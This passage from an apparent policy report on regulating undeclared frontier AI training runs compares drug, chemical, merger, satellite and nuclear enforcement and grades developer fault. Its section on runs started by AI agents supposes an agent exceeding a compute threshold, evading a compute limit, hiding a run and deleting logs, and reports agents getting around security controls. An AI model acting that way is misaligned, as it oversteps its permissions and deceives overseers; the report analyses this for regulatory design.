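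A halt based on danger is more open to a free-speech challenge. One risk the FRONTIER Act covers is that a model will help someone make a weapon, which it would typically do by providing information. The bill limits the problem by excluding help that is publicly available, and the government's interest in preventing mass deaths is about as strong as an interest can be. But a developer could at least argue that the Secretary had stopped the run because of the information the model might provide.

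#### Taking of property

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. A temporary order to stop using property is usually not a taking. During the Second World War the government ordered gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go to more essential mining. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners nothing, because it had not taken possession of the mines. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) the Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, though it suggested that bans of more than a year might deserve special scepticism.

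A pause of days or weeks is therefore fairly safe from a takings claim. But under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order followed by a final order and three renewals could last 405 days, and by then a developer's claim would be much stronger. The government's legal position would also be weaker if it took the weights for itself. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that making farmers hand over part of their raisin crop was a taking, even though raisins are movable goods, not land. Sealing the weights where they are, with a key that neither side can use alone, avoids most of this problem because the developer keeps its property and the government never gets to use it.

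## How other fields treat activities started without notice

Regulators of drug trials, chemicals, mergers and satellites have all dealt with people who start first and tell the government later, or never. In each field the law requires a filing before the activity begins. In all but satellites it also sets a waiting period, which the AI duties described so far lack. A waiting period falls between notice and approval, because the company can't start on the day it files, but in most fields it may go ahead if the regulator doesn't object in time.

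| | Drug trials (US) | New chemicals (US) | Mergers (US and EU) | Satellites (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Testing an unapproved drug on people | Making a chemical that is not on the official inventory | A deal above set financial thresholds | Operating a satellite's radio |
| Waiting period | 30 days | 90 days, extendable to 180 | 30 days in the US, 25 working days in the EU, longer for an in-depth review | None fixed; the operator waits for a licence |
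| Does silence mean consent? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Does a missing notice alone stop the activity? | The trial is unlawful, but a clinical hold requires an application | Production is unlawful | Closing the deal is unlawful, and the EU can order the companies kept apart | Transmitting is unlawful, but nobody can bring the satellite back |
| Who must prove what? | The regulator needs a ground for a hold; the sponsor must then fix the problem | The regulator must make a finding, but missing information counts against the company | The government must show harm to competition | The applicant must show that a licence serves the public interest |
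| Penalty in a real case | $517,496 (University of Pennsylvania) | $190,525 (Cytonix) | €432 million (Illumina), later withdrawn | $900,000 (Swarm) |

### Drug trials

Anyone who wants to test an unapproved drug on people in the United States must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an investigational new drug application. The application takes effect after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, an order to delay a trial or suspend one that has begun.

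According to FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, the agency can put an early clinical trial on hold if participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, if the investigators aren't qualified, if the brochure for investigators is misleading, or if the application contains too little information to assess the risks. The agency can also hold a later-phase trial if its design clearly can't answer the trial's question.

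Insufficient information is the ground for a clinical hold most relevant to AI, because it doesn't require the FDA to show that a drug is dangerous. An archived handbook page, FDA's *Clinical Hold Decision*, describes the hold as a tool for when the agency "does not believe, or cannot confirm" that a study is free of unreasonable risk. A regulator facing an undeclared training run similarly can't confirm that the run is safe.

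Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, the FDA tries to settle the matter with the sponsor (the company or researcher responsible for the trial) before it imposes a hold. It can give the order by telephone but must explain it in writing within 30 days. The sponsor then has to address every deficiency the FDA identified, and the FDA reviews a complete response within 30 days of receiving it. A new trial can start if the FDA doesn't respond, but a trial on hold can't resume until the agency says so. To end a trial permanently, the FDA generally has to propose doing so and let the sponsor respond. Under the regulations in the eCFR, it will usually try informal talks or a hold first.

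The FDA can place a clinical hold only on a trial with an application. If no application was filed, the trial is unlawful from the first dose, but the FDA has to find it and then rely on warnings, courts or prosecutors. In 2013 William Halford, a professor at Southern Illinois University, injected herpes patients with an experimental vaccine in a hotel without filing an application. Journalists revealed this in 2017, after the injections had ended and Halford had died.

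FDA guidance also allows a hold on a declared trial when there is credible evidence that an investigator has committed serious violations, but the legal ground is still the risk to participants. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The FDA found that researchers had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier patients. In January 2000 it suspended all the human trials of the university's gene therapy institute, and in 2005 the university paid $517,496 to settle the government's claims. Suspending all the trials makes sense because an institute that fails to report problems in one trial may have failed to report them in others. An AI regulator that found an undeclared run would likewise have reason to check the developer's declared ones.

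The FDA's timetable is too slow for a halted training run, since a month with idle chips could double the computing bill. Waiting before training would cost much less, because the chips could finish other work, but 30 days might still be too long. According to Erben and colleagues, developers make the final decision on compute three to four weeks before training, so a two-week wait would fit their planning better.

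### New chemicals

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it makes a chemical that isn't on the EPA's inventory. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the notice covers the chemical's identity and use, the expected volume, likely exposure and any existing test data. The U.S. Code allows the EPA to extend its review by up to 90 days.

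Until 2016, a company could start producing a new chemical if the review period ended without EPA action. Congress then required the agency to make a finding on every new chemical. EPA's *Regulatory Determinations made under Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act* explains that if the agency misses its deadline, it normally has to refund the company's fee, but the company still can't start. The refund gives the agency only a mild reason to hurry, and the company bears most of the losses from a delay.

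The law also makes the company bear the consequences of missing information. If the EPA lacks the information to make a reasoned evaluation, it must prohibit or limit production as far as necessary to protect against unreasonable risk, and it may not weigh the costs. It can allow limited production while the company carries out tests. An AI regulator could similarly let an undeclared run continue up to a fixed amount of compute while the regulator examines a checkpoint.

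In 2022 EPA inspectors found signs that Cytonix, a maker of fluorinated materials, had broken the rules on new chemicals by not filing a required notice. The company said it had mistakenly believed the chemical was already on the agency's inventory. National Law Review's *EAB Issues Consent Agreement and Final Order for TSCA Section 5 Violations* (2025) reports that Cytonix stopped production and quarantined its stock once it learned of the problem. The company agreed to pay $190,525 without admitting or denying the specific allegations, and it must document how it disposes of the stock.

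The penalty didn't depend on proof that the chemical had hurt anyone. But the settlement came about three years after the inspection, and production stopped promptly only because the company cooperated. Enforcement that slow would not halt a month-long training run.

Companies can sometimes correct a missing notice by filing late. According to the EPA (2026), Wilbur-Ellis, an agricultural company, made a new chemical at least 29 times at four sites without notice. It filed the notice afterwards and paid $630,737, which also covered other reporting breaches. In an older case, Dover Chemical paid $1.4 million for unauthorised production. The EPA explains that Dover stopped making short-chain chlorinated paraffins, which persist in the environment and build up in living things, but agreed to submit notices for various medium- and long-chain products. Both companies were penalised for the missing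 notices, but what happened to each product depended more on its hazards.

Chemical law's research exemption would be a poor model for AI. The EPA exempts chemicals that companies make only in small quantities for research, because few people are likely to be exposed. Frontier training runs are also research and development, though on an enormous scale, so a general research exemption would cover many of the runs that a notice duty is meant to reveal. Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act already creates this problem.

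The American chemical rules may change. SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reports that more than 30 scientists, health professionals and public health advocates have urged the Senate not to weaken the Toxic Substances Control Act.

### Mergers

Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, then wait while the agencies investigate. The first stage lasts 30 days, and the agencies can extend it by demanding more information. If the waiting period ends without a challenge, the companies may close the deal. The government has to persuade a court to block it. In the EU, the European Commission can block a merger itself, but the law treats the deal as approved if the Commission misses its deadline.

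Merging companies are "gun-jumping" if they combine without filing the required notice, or file but don't wait as required. The record American penalty is $5.6 million, which the FTC announced in January 2025. The oil producer Verdun had agreed to buy EP Energy for $1.4 billion. According to the FTC's complaint, EP let Verdun and its sister company XCL control important parts of its business for 94 days during the waiting period. The penalty was about $60,000 for each of those days, and its total was 0.4 per cent of the purchase price. The buyers paid half of it and the seller paid the rest (Gibson Dunn, 2025).

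The buyers had ordered EP to stop planned drilling, and the complaint says this left EP short of crude oil when prices were at multi-year highs. Reversing a merger later doesn't repair that kind of harm.

#### Illumina and Grail

The biggest European gun-jumping case began in September 2020, when Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, announced it would buy Grail, the developer of a blood test for cancer. Grail had no turnover anywhere, so the deal fell below the notification thresholds. After a complaint, the European Commission invited EU countries to refer the deal to it, and France and others did. Illumina filed a notification but disputed the Commission's jurisdiction. It closed the deal on 18 August 2021, during the review.

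The European Commission's response to Illumina's purchase of Grail is a good precedent for provisionally halting a training run because its developer failed to give notice. Article 8(5)(a) of the EU Merger Regulation allows interim measures when companies close a deal before the Commission has decided whether it is harmful. According to the Commission's *Mergers* (2021), Grail had to stay separate under an independent manager and prepare in case the deal was undone. Illumina had to keep funding Grail, and the companies could share confidential information only in limited circumstances. These measures are close to pausing a run and sealing its checkpoints. The AI Act has no equivalent power for missing notices, but the EU could adapt this one.

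A similar order against an AI training run would have to come faster. The Commission issued its order 72 days after Illumina closed the deal, partly because it heard the companies first. In 72 days, the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples would perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than enough to complete two runs of 10^26 FLOP.

In July 2023 the Commission fined Illumina about €432 million and Grail a symbolic €1,000. According to A&O Shearman's *European Commission's record gun-jumping fine on Illumina serves as warning*, the Commission found that the companies had knowingly broken the rule. It objected in particular that Illumina had weighed the risk of a fine against a $300 million fee it might owe if the deal failed. Only a legal ceiling of 10 per cent of turnover limited Illumina's fine. An AI developer deciding whether to wait for a regulator could make a similar calculation.

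On 3 September 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that national authorities couldn't refer a deal that they had no power to review under their own laws. Three days later the Commission withdrew the fine, the ban on the merger and its other decisions in the case, according to the European Commission's *Commission decision withdrawing decisions in cases M.10188* (2024). But Illumina, which was also under pressure from the FTC, had already spun Grail off in June. In October 2025 the two companies were seeking tens of millions of euros in legal costs, according to Crofts's *Illumina, Grail seek to recoup litigation costs over EU merger fight* (2025). Grail also wants damages, according to MLex's *Grail seeks EU damages, costs over illegal veto on Illumina deal*.

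According to the summary in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024), merger notification thresholds guarantee foreseeability and legal certainty, and companies must be able to work out easily whether a deal needs review. The same reasoning supports using a fixed compute threshold for training runs and publishing the rule for counting compute in advance. The case is also a reason to be cautious about the argument that Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission pause training. The Commission lost because it read one of its powers too broadly, and a developer that lost a month of training to a similar mistake would probably claim compensation too.

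### Satellites

A satellite operator needs a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before it can exchange radio signals with ground stations in the United States. The operator must wait for the FCC's approval and cannot assume it after a fixed period.

Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, applied to operate four satellites measuring about 10 by 10 by 3 centimetres. The FCC refused in December 2017 because it feared that objects so small would be hard to track and therefore harder for other spacecraft to avoid. Swarm launched them anyway in January 2018, on an Indian rocket.

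The FCC couldn't get the satellites back. It suspended a permission it had given for Swarm's next satellites and opened an investigation, which found that Swarm had exchanged signals with the first four for more than a week. The company had also tested other radio equipment without permission. In December 2018 it agreed to pay $900,000, accept closer oversight and notify the FCC before future launches. Commissioner Michael O'Rielly said the penalty was probably too small to deter others but that the bad publicity might.

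The FCC's suspension of Swarm is the most useful part of the case for AI. A regulator that discovers a finished training run can't halt it, but it can block the developer's next run until it understands what happened. The block should last no longer than that. Swarm's suspension was temporary, and in 2019 the FCC licensed the company to operate 150 satellites.

Swarm also relied on a launch company. If that company had required proof of an American licence, the satellites would have stayed on the ground. A data centre could likewise ask customers for proof of notice.

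### Which of these a training run resembles

A drug trial exposes known people to danger from the first dose. They have agreed to take part, and the FDA has a particular duty to protect them. A training run normally puts nobody in direct danger while it is under way. The danger comes from theft, internal use, release or loss of control, and it falls on people who never agreed to the risk. The lack of direct danger during training weakens the case for stopping every undeclared run as urgently as an undeclared trial. But stopping treatment can harm patients, so the FDA can let them stay on a drug, whereas a paused model can be stored without damage.

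While a run is in progress, the better comparison is with a merger that closed too early. In both cases, the regulator can keep things as they are and decide later whether the activity may go on. A run is easier to pause and resume than a merger is to undo, since training can restart from a checkpoint, while separating Grail from Illumina took 34 months. But neither pausing a run nor undoing a merger reverses the spread of information. A court can't make companies forget confidential plans they have read, and sealing a model's weights doesn't remove copies that somebody has already made.

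Once a model has been released or stolen, it is more like Swarm's satellites, because nobody can reliably recall it. The model may be worse, since a satellite in low orbit can't copy itself and eventually falls and burns up. Satellite operators also know their launch date. A developer can choose when to release a model but not when somebody steals it, so the regulator can't safely put off security checks until training ends.

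Chemical law is probably the best guide to what a halting order should contain. A new chemical's effects may be untested, and the danger depends on where it goes, so the obvious response is to stop production, account for the stock and keep it in one place. That is harder with AI because models can be copied digitally. A single finding may be enough to clear a chemical, since its properties stay the same from batch to batch, but a model gains abilities during training, so an AI regulator may need to test it again at later checkpoints.

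### Regulation without good measurements

All these comparisons face the objection that mature regulators can measure the risks they regulate. Toxicologists can estimate what dose of a chemical is harmful, economists can calculate market shares, and radar operators know roughly how small an object they can track. No comparable test can show that further training of a frontier model is safe.

*Certified Safe* (2024) accepts much of this objection, even though it proposes a stricter system than notice. Developers would need authorisation before training a model above a compute threshold, under a scheme based on aircraft certification. They would submit a timetable, estimates of how the model's capabilities would develop, and evidence of their security. The paper lists obstacles to this scheme, including a lack of specific requirements for a deployment-ready model, a lack of reliable experiments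 to test them, and doubts about whether a compute threshold can filter out safe models. Aviation has a much better record to draw on. *Certified Safe* counts two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year.

An AI regulator would also gain experience slowly. It would receive between five and 20 notices a year, based on Belfield's estimate of the number of frontier runs, while the American merger agencies typically receive around 2,000 filings. With so few notices, officials could examine each one closely, but they would have little basis for estimating how often an undeclared run leads to serious harm.

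In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. It contained a poisonous solvent and killed more than 100 people. The FDA had no power to seize the medicine for being dangerous, but could seize it for being mislabelled, because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. *Certified Safe* describes how Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. At first the FDA had only 60 days to refuse a drug. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, Congress gave the FDA 180 days and required trials of safety and effectiveness.

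The FDA's power to delay drugs came before much of the testing that now supports it. But chemists in 1937 already knew how to test for poison, and a laboratory identified the poisonous solvent once somebody looked. AI researchers don't yet have equivalent tests for every serious danger, and a power to halt training won't by itself produce them.

The lack of measurements matters little for a short pause based on a missing notice, but much more when the regulator has to decide whether training may resume. The FDA can tell a sponsor that an animal study is missing, and the sponsor can run it. An AI developer might have no way to prove that further training would be safe.

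An AI law could still let the regulator halt training for insufficient information, as the FDA can halt a trial, if the missing information were limited to records and test results that the developer can supply. An FDA hold stays in place if the agency doesn't respond, but an AI law should let training resume if the regulator misses its deadline without finding a danger. The deadline should run from the developer's complete answer, as the FDA's does, because otherwise a developer could restart its run by sending half the documents and waiting.

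## Degrees of fault

Belfield would let sanctions depend on culpability, so a regulator needs a scale for measuring it. Cytonix said it failed to give notice by mistake. Illumina's conduct looks much worse because, according to the European Commission, it knowingly closed its deal too early.

### From honest mistake to concealment

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state criminal laws, defines four degrees of fault: negligence, recklessness, knowledge and purpose. Blameless error ranks below all four.

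| Degree of fault | Meaning | Example of a missed notice |
|---|---|---|
| Blameless error | The developer took reasonable care and still broke the rule | A cloud company's meter under-reports the compute, and no sensible check would have revealed it |
| Negligence | The developer should have seen a serious risk of a breach but didn't | Two teams train the same model, and nobody has the job of adding up their compute |
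| Recklessness | The developer saw the risk and went ahead without a good reason | An engineer warns that the run may well cross the threshold, and the manager doesn't ask for a new estimate |
| Knowledge | The developer knew that notice was due and didn't give it | The compliance chief has an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP but lets the deadline pass during a busy product launch |
| Purpose | The developer wanted to keep the regulator from finding out | Executives spread the run over several cloud accounts so that none of them looks large |

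Awareness of the risk separates recklessness from negligence, and old emails often show whether a developer was aware. Knowledge requires near-certainty. A manager who ignores a forecast of a 60 per cent chance of crossing the threshold is reckless, while one who ignores a forecast of 99 per cent acts knowingly. Purpose matters to a regulator because a developer that set out to hide a run may also be hiding checkpoints.

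The Code counts only gross departures from reasonable care as negligence, because it deals with crimes. The standard for a civil duty to notify could be lower, so that ordinary carelessness would be enough for a violation.

A developer can be at fault over the danger of a run as well as over the missing notice, and American sentencing rules for environmental crime make a similar distinction. Under amendments the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) published in April, a defendant who fails to report pollution still gets a lower offence level if they neither knew nor had reason to believe that the failure made environmental harm much more likely. The same amendments delete a rule that made judges sentence a reporting offence meant to conceal pollution as severely as the pollution itself. An AI law would do better to include such a rule, because otherwise a developer with a dangerous run might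 prefer the penalty for not giving notice.

### Strict liability with graded penalties

Under strict liability, anyone who breaks a rule is liable, whatever their state of mind. For a notice duty, the regulator would only have to show that a notice was due and didn't arrive.

Strict liability makes sense for this breach because most evidence of fault is in the developer's own messages and meeting notes, which a regulator may need months to obtain, and because the developer chooses how much compute to use and can measure it. The usual objection, that strict liability punishes people who did everything they could, is strong when the penalty is severe. It has little force if a blameless developer only has to file the notice, answer questions and accept a short pause.

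The EU's AI Act comes close to this arrangement. Article 52 does not mention fault, so a provider that misses the notice deadline is in breach no matter how careful it was. But the European Commission can fine a provider under Article 101 only if the infringement was intentional or negligent.

### What a company knows

Fault depends on what somebody knew or should have known. A company's knowledge is spread among its staff, and courts have attributed that knowledge to the company in several ways.

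The narrowest approach counts only what senior people knew. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), Britain's highest court cleared a supermarket chain over a misleading price because the person at fault was a store manager, too junior for his fault to count as the company's. This rule favours large companies, where executives are further from the details. American federal law is broader. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), organisations are generally liable for offences their agents commit. A company could therefore be guilty if one engineer knowingly withheld a notice to help it.

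Courts have sometimes combined what different employees knew to decide what their company knew. *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), like the cases here, involved a failure to report. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash using several cheques, each for less than $10,000, and the bank didn't file the reports the law required for cash transactions above that amount. A federal appeals court upheld the bank's conviction and accepted that the jury could combine its employees' knowledge. The idea remains contested, and in 2010 another appeals court rejected it as a way to prove that the contractor SAIC had knowingly made false claims for government money.

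A company's combined knowledge is a good basis for deciding when a notice is due, but a poor one for calling a breach deliberate. Suppose one team has used 6 × 10^24 FLOP on a model and another has used 5 × 10^24. The company's records show that the model has passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the period for giving notice should start. But if nobody added the two figures, the company was negligent in not having someone do so, and did not decide to break the law.

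A company may also avoid learning the facts on purpose. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a manufacturer had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patent problems without mentioning the copying. The U.S. Supreme Court treated this as equivalent to knowledge. Under its test, a person must believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A research director who told staff to stop forecasting compute because the forecast was approaching the threshold would meet that test.

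The Sentencing Commission uses a looser definition, under which people are "willfully ignorant" if they knew of circumstances that would lead a reasonable person to investigate but didn't investigate. That would cover a director who merely ignored the forecasts. The looser test suits a duty that takes an afternoon to perform, though it treats some people who were only careless as badly as those who knew.

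### How the American nuclear regulator grades violations

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has published an enforcement policy since 1980. The latest revision took effect on 27 February 2026 (NRC, 2026). The details here come from the draft that the agency's chairman approved with edits in Wright's *Notation Vote Response Sheet*.

The NRC assigns a severity level to most violations outside its separate system for power reactors. Level I covers violations that had or could have had serious consequences, and Level IV covers those with little or no potential for harm. Minor violations fall below Level IV, and the company only has to correct them. Officials choose a level by considering the violation's actual and potential consequences, whether it interfered with the NRC's oversight, and whether it was wilful.

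The third of these considerations covers failures to report. The NRC regards even accidental ones as important because it relies on companies' records to know whether plants are safe. A violation is typically at least Level III if senior staff were involved and the information would probably have changed the NRC's decision. It is typically Level IV if the decision would probably have been the same. An AI regulator could likewise treat a failure to report a training run as more serious if it would have questioned the run than if it would have let it proceed.

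The NRC treats a violation as wilful if it was deliberate or showed "careless disregard", which is close to recklessness. A wilful violation is typically rated at least Level III, even if its consequences would not justify that level. Officials also consider the person's seniority and training, and any economic advantage from the violation. Economic advantage could matter a great deal in AI, where a developer may withhold a notice to stay ahead of a competitor.

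The NRC normally doesn't cite a company for failing to report something the company was unaware of. That is reasonable for a hidden crack in a pipe, but it would be a mistake for AI, because a developer can always find out how much compute it is using. The NRC normally does cite a company that knew the facts but didn't realise it had to report them. Likewise, a developer that knew its run would use 3 × 10^25 FLOP should be penalised even if it didn't know it had to give notice.

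The NRC is lenient towards companies that find and fix less serious problems themselves. It can record a Level IV violation without a formal citation if the company restores compliance within a reasonable time and the violation isn't a repeat caused by poor corrective action. It can do this even for a wilful violation if a junior employee acted alone, management wasn't at fault, and the company promptly told the NRC and took strong corrective action.

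Few violations lead to fines, even among the more serious ones. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) counts 71 actions in 2025 under the process for serious violations. The NRC issued a notice of violation without a fine in 56 of them and proposed a fine in 12, two of which involved wilfulness. An earlier version of the NRC's policy (2019) allowed a separate fine for every day a violation continued, if the company knew of a Level III or worse violation and had a clear chance to correct it. A daily fine would fit an undeclared run well, since training progresses each day the developer fails to give notice.

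The NRC can order a shutdown without first deciding who was to blame, and it can let a plant keep operating despite a violation if the risk is low. But the draft that Wright approved also allows a shutdown when a company's failure of control is so serious that it "calls into question the licensee's ability to ensure adequate protection". In that case, fault matters because it is evidence of risk. Similarly, if a developer falsified its compute records, a regulator would have reason to doubt its claims about security, and a longer pause to check those claims would not be a punishment.

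### The Sentencing Guidelines score

American judges consult a more mechanical system, written by the U.S. Sentencing Commission, when they sentence companies for federal crimes. They start with a base fine, which is the largest of an amount set by the seriousness of the offence, the company's gain, and any loss the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. A culpability score then determines how much they multiply the base fine.

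| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score | 5 |
| Senior staff took part in, condoned or were wilfully ignorant of the offence, or tolerance of it was pervasive | +1 to +5, rising with the number of employees |
| Similar misconduct in the past five or ten years | +1 or +2 |
| Violation of a court order or of probation | +1 or +2 |
| Obstruction of justice | +3 |
| Effective compliance programme | −3 |
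| Prompt self-reporting, full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility | −5 |
| Full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility, without self-reporting | −2 |
| Acceptance of responsibility only | −1 |

A company can receive only one of the last three reductions. A score of 0 or less gives a fine of 0.05 to 0.20 times the base, a score of 5 gives 1 to 2 times, and a score of 10 or more gives 2 to 4 times. The court must also add any gain that the company hasn't already given up.

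These are the rules in the November 2025 manual. Resch (2026), in *U.S. Sentencing Commission*, lists seven amendments for November 2026, including inflation adjustments to dollar amounts, but doesn't mention the culpability score. The fine calculation applies only to certain crimes, and a missed notice would often be a civil matter, so an AI regulator would be borrowing the method.

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, each have 6,000 employees and face an illustrative base fine of $10 million. Alder leaves a late stage of training out of its compute estimate. Its compliance team finds the mistake in a routine check and reports it the next day. Birch's chief executive decides not to declare a run and, when the regulator starts to investigate, orders staff to delete the job logs.

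| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 5 | 5 |
| Senior involvement | 0 | +5 |
| Obstruction | 0 | +3 |
| Compliance programme | −3 | 0 |
| Self-reporting and cooperation | −5 | 0 |
| Total | −3 | 13 |
| Multiplier | 0.05 to 0.20 | 2 to 4 |
| Fine | $0.5–2 million | $20–40 million |

Birch pays at least ten times as much as Alder for the same missing document. Birch would get no credit for a compliance programme on paper, because its chief executive took part. It gets three points for obstruction because of the deleted logs. Hiding the run beforehand would not add those points, since the obstruction has to occur during the investigation, prosecution or sentencing. If Birch had cooperated fully and accepted responsibility when the regulator found the run, its score would have been 8 and its fine $16–32 million.

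Alder's score shows a weakness in the incentives to report. If the regulator had found the mistake before Alder did, and Alder had then cooperated and accepted responsibility, the score would have been 0 and the range of fines would have been the same. Reporting lowers the fine mainly because of a separate rule that a company loses its credit for a compliance programme if it learns of an offence and unreasonably delays reporting it. If Alder's compliance team had known about the error and not reported it before the regulator found it, without senior staff knowing, the score would have been 3 and the fine $6–12 million.

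Headcount is also a poor measure of an AI company's size. The size adjustment adds points only when senior staff are involved in the violation or tolerance of it is pervasive, so it doesn't penalise Alder just for being large. But a developer with 40 employees could rent 100,000 chips, and its chief executive's involvement would add only one point, compared with five at Birch. An AI regulator could base the adjustment on compute instead.

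### Hard cases

Suppose a developer books 20,000 chips for 13 days and plans to train on as much data as they can process in that time. It expects the chips to run at 40 per cent of their peak speed, for a total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP. They run at 50 per cent, so the run crosses the 10^25 threshold on day 12 and ends at about 1.1 × 10^25. The original estimate was reasonable, and the final figure is within the European Commission's 30 per cent margin. But by day 3 the logs already show 25 per cent more compute than planned. If nobody checks them, the developer is negligent. If an engineer points out the trend and a manager ignores it, the developer is reckless. If the manager sees the run cross the threshold and still gives no notice, the violation is knowing. Because a developer can go from no fault to a knowing violation within ten days, the regulator should judge fault at each stage of the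 run, not only at its start.

An unclear rule reduces fault, but only for a developer that tried to follow it. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a company isn't reckless if it follows a mistaken but reasonable reading of an unclear law. In *SuperValu* (2023), a case about false claims on government health programmes, it held that the company's actual beliefs at the time matter, not a reading that its lawyers could defend later. A developer that left synthetic data out of its count before any guidance existed would have a good defence, unless its lawyers had warned that the data probably counted. Since giving notice takes so little effort, a developer in doubt would be sensible to file and say which items are in dispute. A regulator could encourage this by promising not to treat such a notice as an admission that notice was required.

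A developer should remain responsible for a breach caused by a contractor's error, but the penalty may be reduced. The NRC holds companies responsible for what their contractors do, and the Sentencing Commission counts an independent contractor with authority to act for a company as its agent. For example, a contractor adding up a developer's compute might miss one of three cloud accounts, each with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and report 8 × 10^24 instead of 1.2 × 10^25. If the developer's finance department had paid all three bills, the developer could have found the error by comparing the contractor's total with the invoices, and it was negligent if it didn't. If the cloud company had sent a false bill, the developer might be blameless, and any fault of the cloud company would need separate treatment.

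#### A run started by an AI agent

Fault is harder to assign when an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, starts the run. Suppose a developer gives an agent access to a computing cluster and tells it to improve a model's mathematical ability. The agent tries several methods, finds that more training works best, and continues until the model has passed the notice threshold, though no person chose that run or knew how large it was.

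If an AI system starts a training run, the developer should still owe the notice, because otherwise it could escape the duty by delegating the decision. A statute could ensure this by covering any training done on a developer's behalf, whether a person or a machine starts it. Fault is harder to settle because the Sentencing Commission defines a company's agent as an "individual". Under that definition, information held by the AI system doesn't count as an employee's knowledge, so fault has to depend on the people who set the system to work.

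Most of these cases would involve negligence or recklessness, because the developer decided how many chips the system could use, whether a person had to approve large jobs, and who read the logs. At the speed assumed earlier, an agent would need more than nine months to reach 10^25 FLOP with 1,000 chips, but three days with 100,000. A developer that gave it the larger cluster without a compute limit could hardly call the result unforeseeable, particularly after the Hugging Face incident, in which agents got around security controls. The limit should apply to all training on the same line of weights, because several agents could otherwise split the training between them and each stay under it.

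A developer could be blameless if it had set a sensible compute limit and monitored it, but the agent found an unknown flaw in the software that enforced it. If staff stopped the run as soon as they discovered it and reported it, there would be little reason to fine the company. Halting the run would still be fully justified, because a system that evades a compute limit is dangerous in itself.

The Sentencing Guidelines score would be a poor measure of fault when an AI agent carried out the deception. If Birch's AI system had hidden the run and deleted the logs without any human instruction, Birch would not receive the five points for senior involvement or the three for obstruction. Its score would be 5 before any credit for compliance or cooperation, and its fine would fall from $20–40 million to $10–20 million. A company would therefore look less culpable as it handed more research to AI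 systems. A regulator could correct this by treating executives as wilfully ignorant if they let AI systems start large runs without human approval or an independent record of compute.

### Does grading by fault reward ignorance?

Grading penalties by fault gives companies a reason to avoid information. If the penalty for negligence is lighter than for a knowing violation, an executive may prefer not to see the compute forecast. The definition of wilful ignorance covers the worst cases, but wilful ignorance takes work to prove. A simpler remedy is to require every developer near the threshold to keep a current estimate and name the person responsible for it. A company without an estimate would then be breaking a second rule, so it could no longer reduce its total penalty by staying ignorant.

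Investigating fault also takes time. The European Commission fined Illumina almost two years after the company closed its deal. The delay matters less if the regulator can halt a run on the missing notice alone and examine fault later. The regulator can also save time by simplifying the inquiry. The NRC broadly divides violations into wilful and other, and its *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) describes a new "graded approach" to the panels that decide cases, meant to make them more efficient. An AI law could presume negligence once the regulator proves a breach, unless the developer shows that it took reasonable care. The regulator would still have to prove recklessness or anything worse.

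Ignoring fault would do more damage because it would discourage honest reporting. If the fine is the same for everyone, a developer that discovers its own mistake does better to stay silent unless it is certain to be caught. The Guidelines score changes that calculation. Suppose a developer of Birch's size has no effective compliance programme and discovers that it missed a notice by accident. If it reports promptly, cooperates and accepts responsibility, it scores 0, and the middle of its range is 0.125 times the base fine. If its executives stay silent and cooperate only once caught, it scores 8, and the middle is 2.4 times. Reporting is then cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is above about 5 per cent:

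0.125 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 0.05.

Real companies may not respond this way. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations* covers the 36 organisations whose fines courts calculated under these rules in fiscal year 2025. None received credit for reporting itself, only one had an effective compliance programme, and five had obstructed justice. The table includes only convicted organisations, and federal prosecutors often decline to charge companies that come forward, so these figures don't prove that the credit fails. But they suggest that a discount at sentencing may be less attractive than a good chance of no penalty at all.

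According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considers it a good sign that a large share of its cases end without a fine, because this shows that most companies find and correct violations themselves. Leniency isn't the only reason they do this, since nuclear companies also face regular inspections and need to keep their licences. An AI regulator with fewer inspectors would depend more on what companies chose to tell it. It should therefore promise not to fine a developer for a first, honest mistake that the developer reports before anyone asks.

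That promise needs a short deadline. The Sentencing Commission allows a company reasonable time to investigate internally before reporting an offence. Two weeks might be reasonable for a suspected bribe, but it is about half of a 29-day training run. A developer should have to send a short warning within a day of discovering that it has probably missed a notice, and explain how the mistake happened once it knows.

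## Fines and other sanctions on developers

The laws and bills of 2025 and 2026 mostly penalise developers with fines, which range from $10,000 a day to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Whether a fine of either size deters a developer depends on what the developer gains by not giving notice and how likely it is to be caught.

### How large a fine has to be

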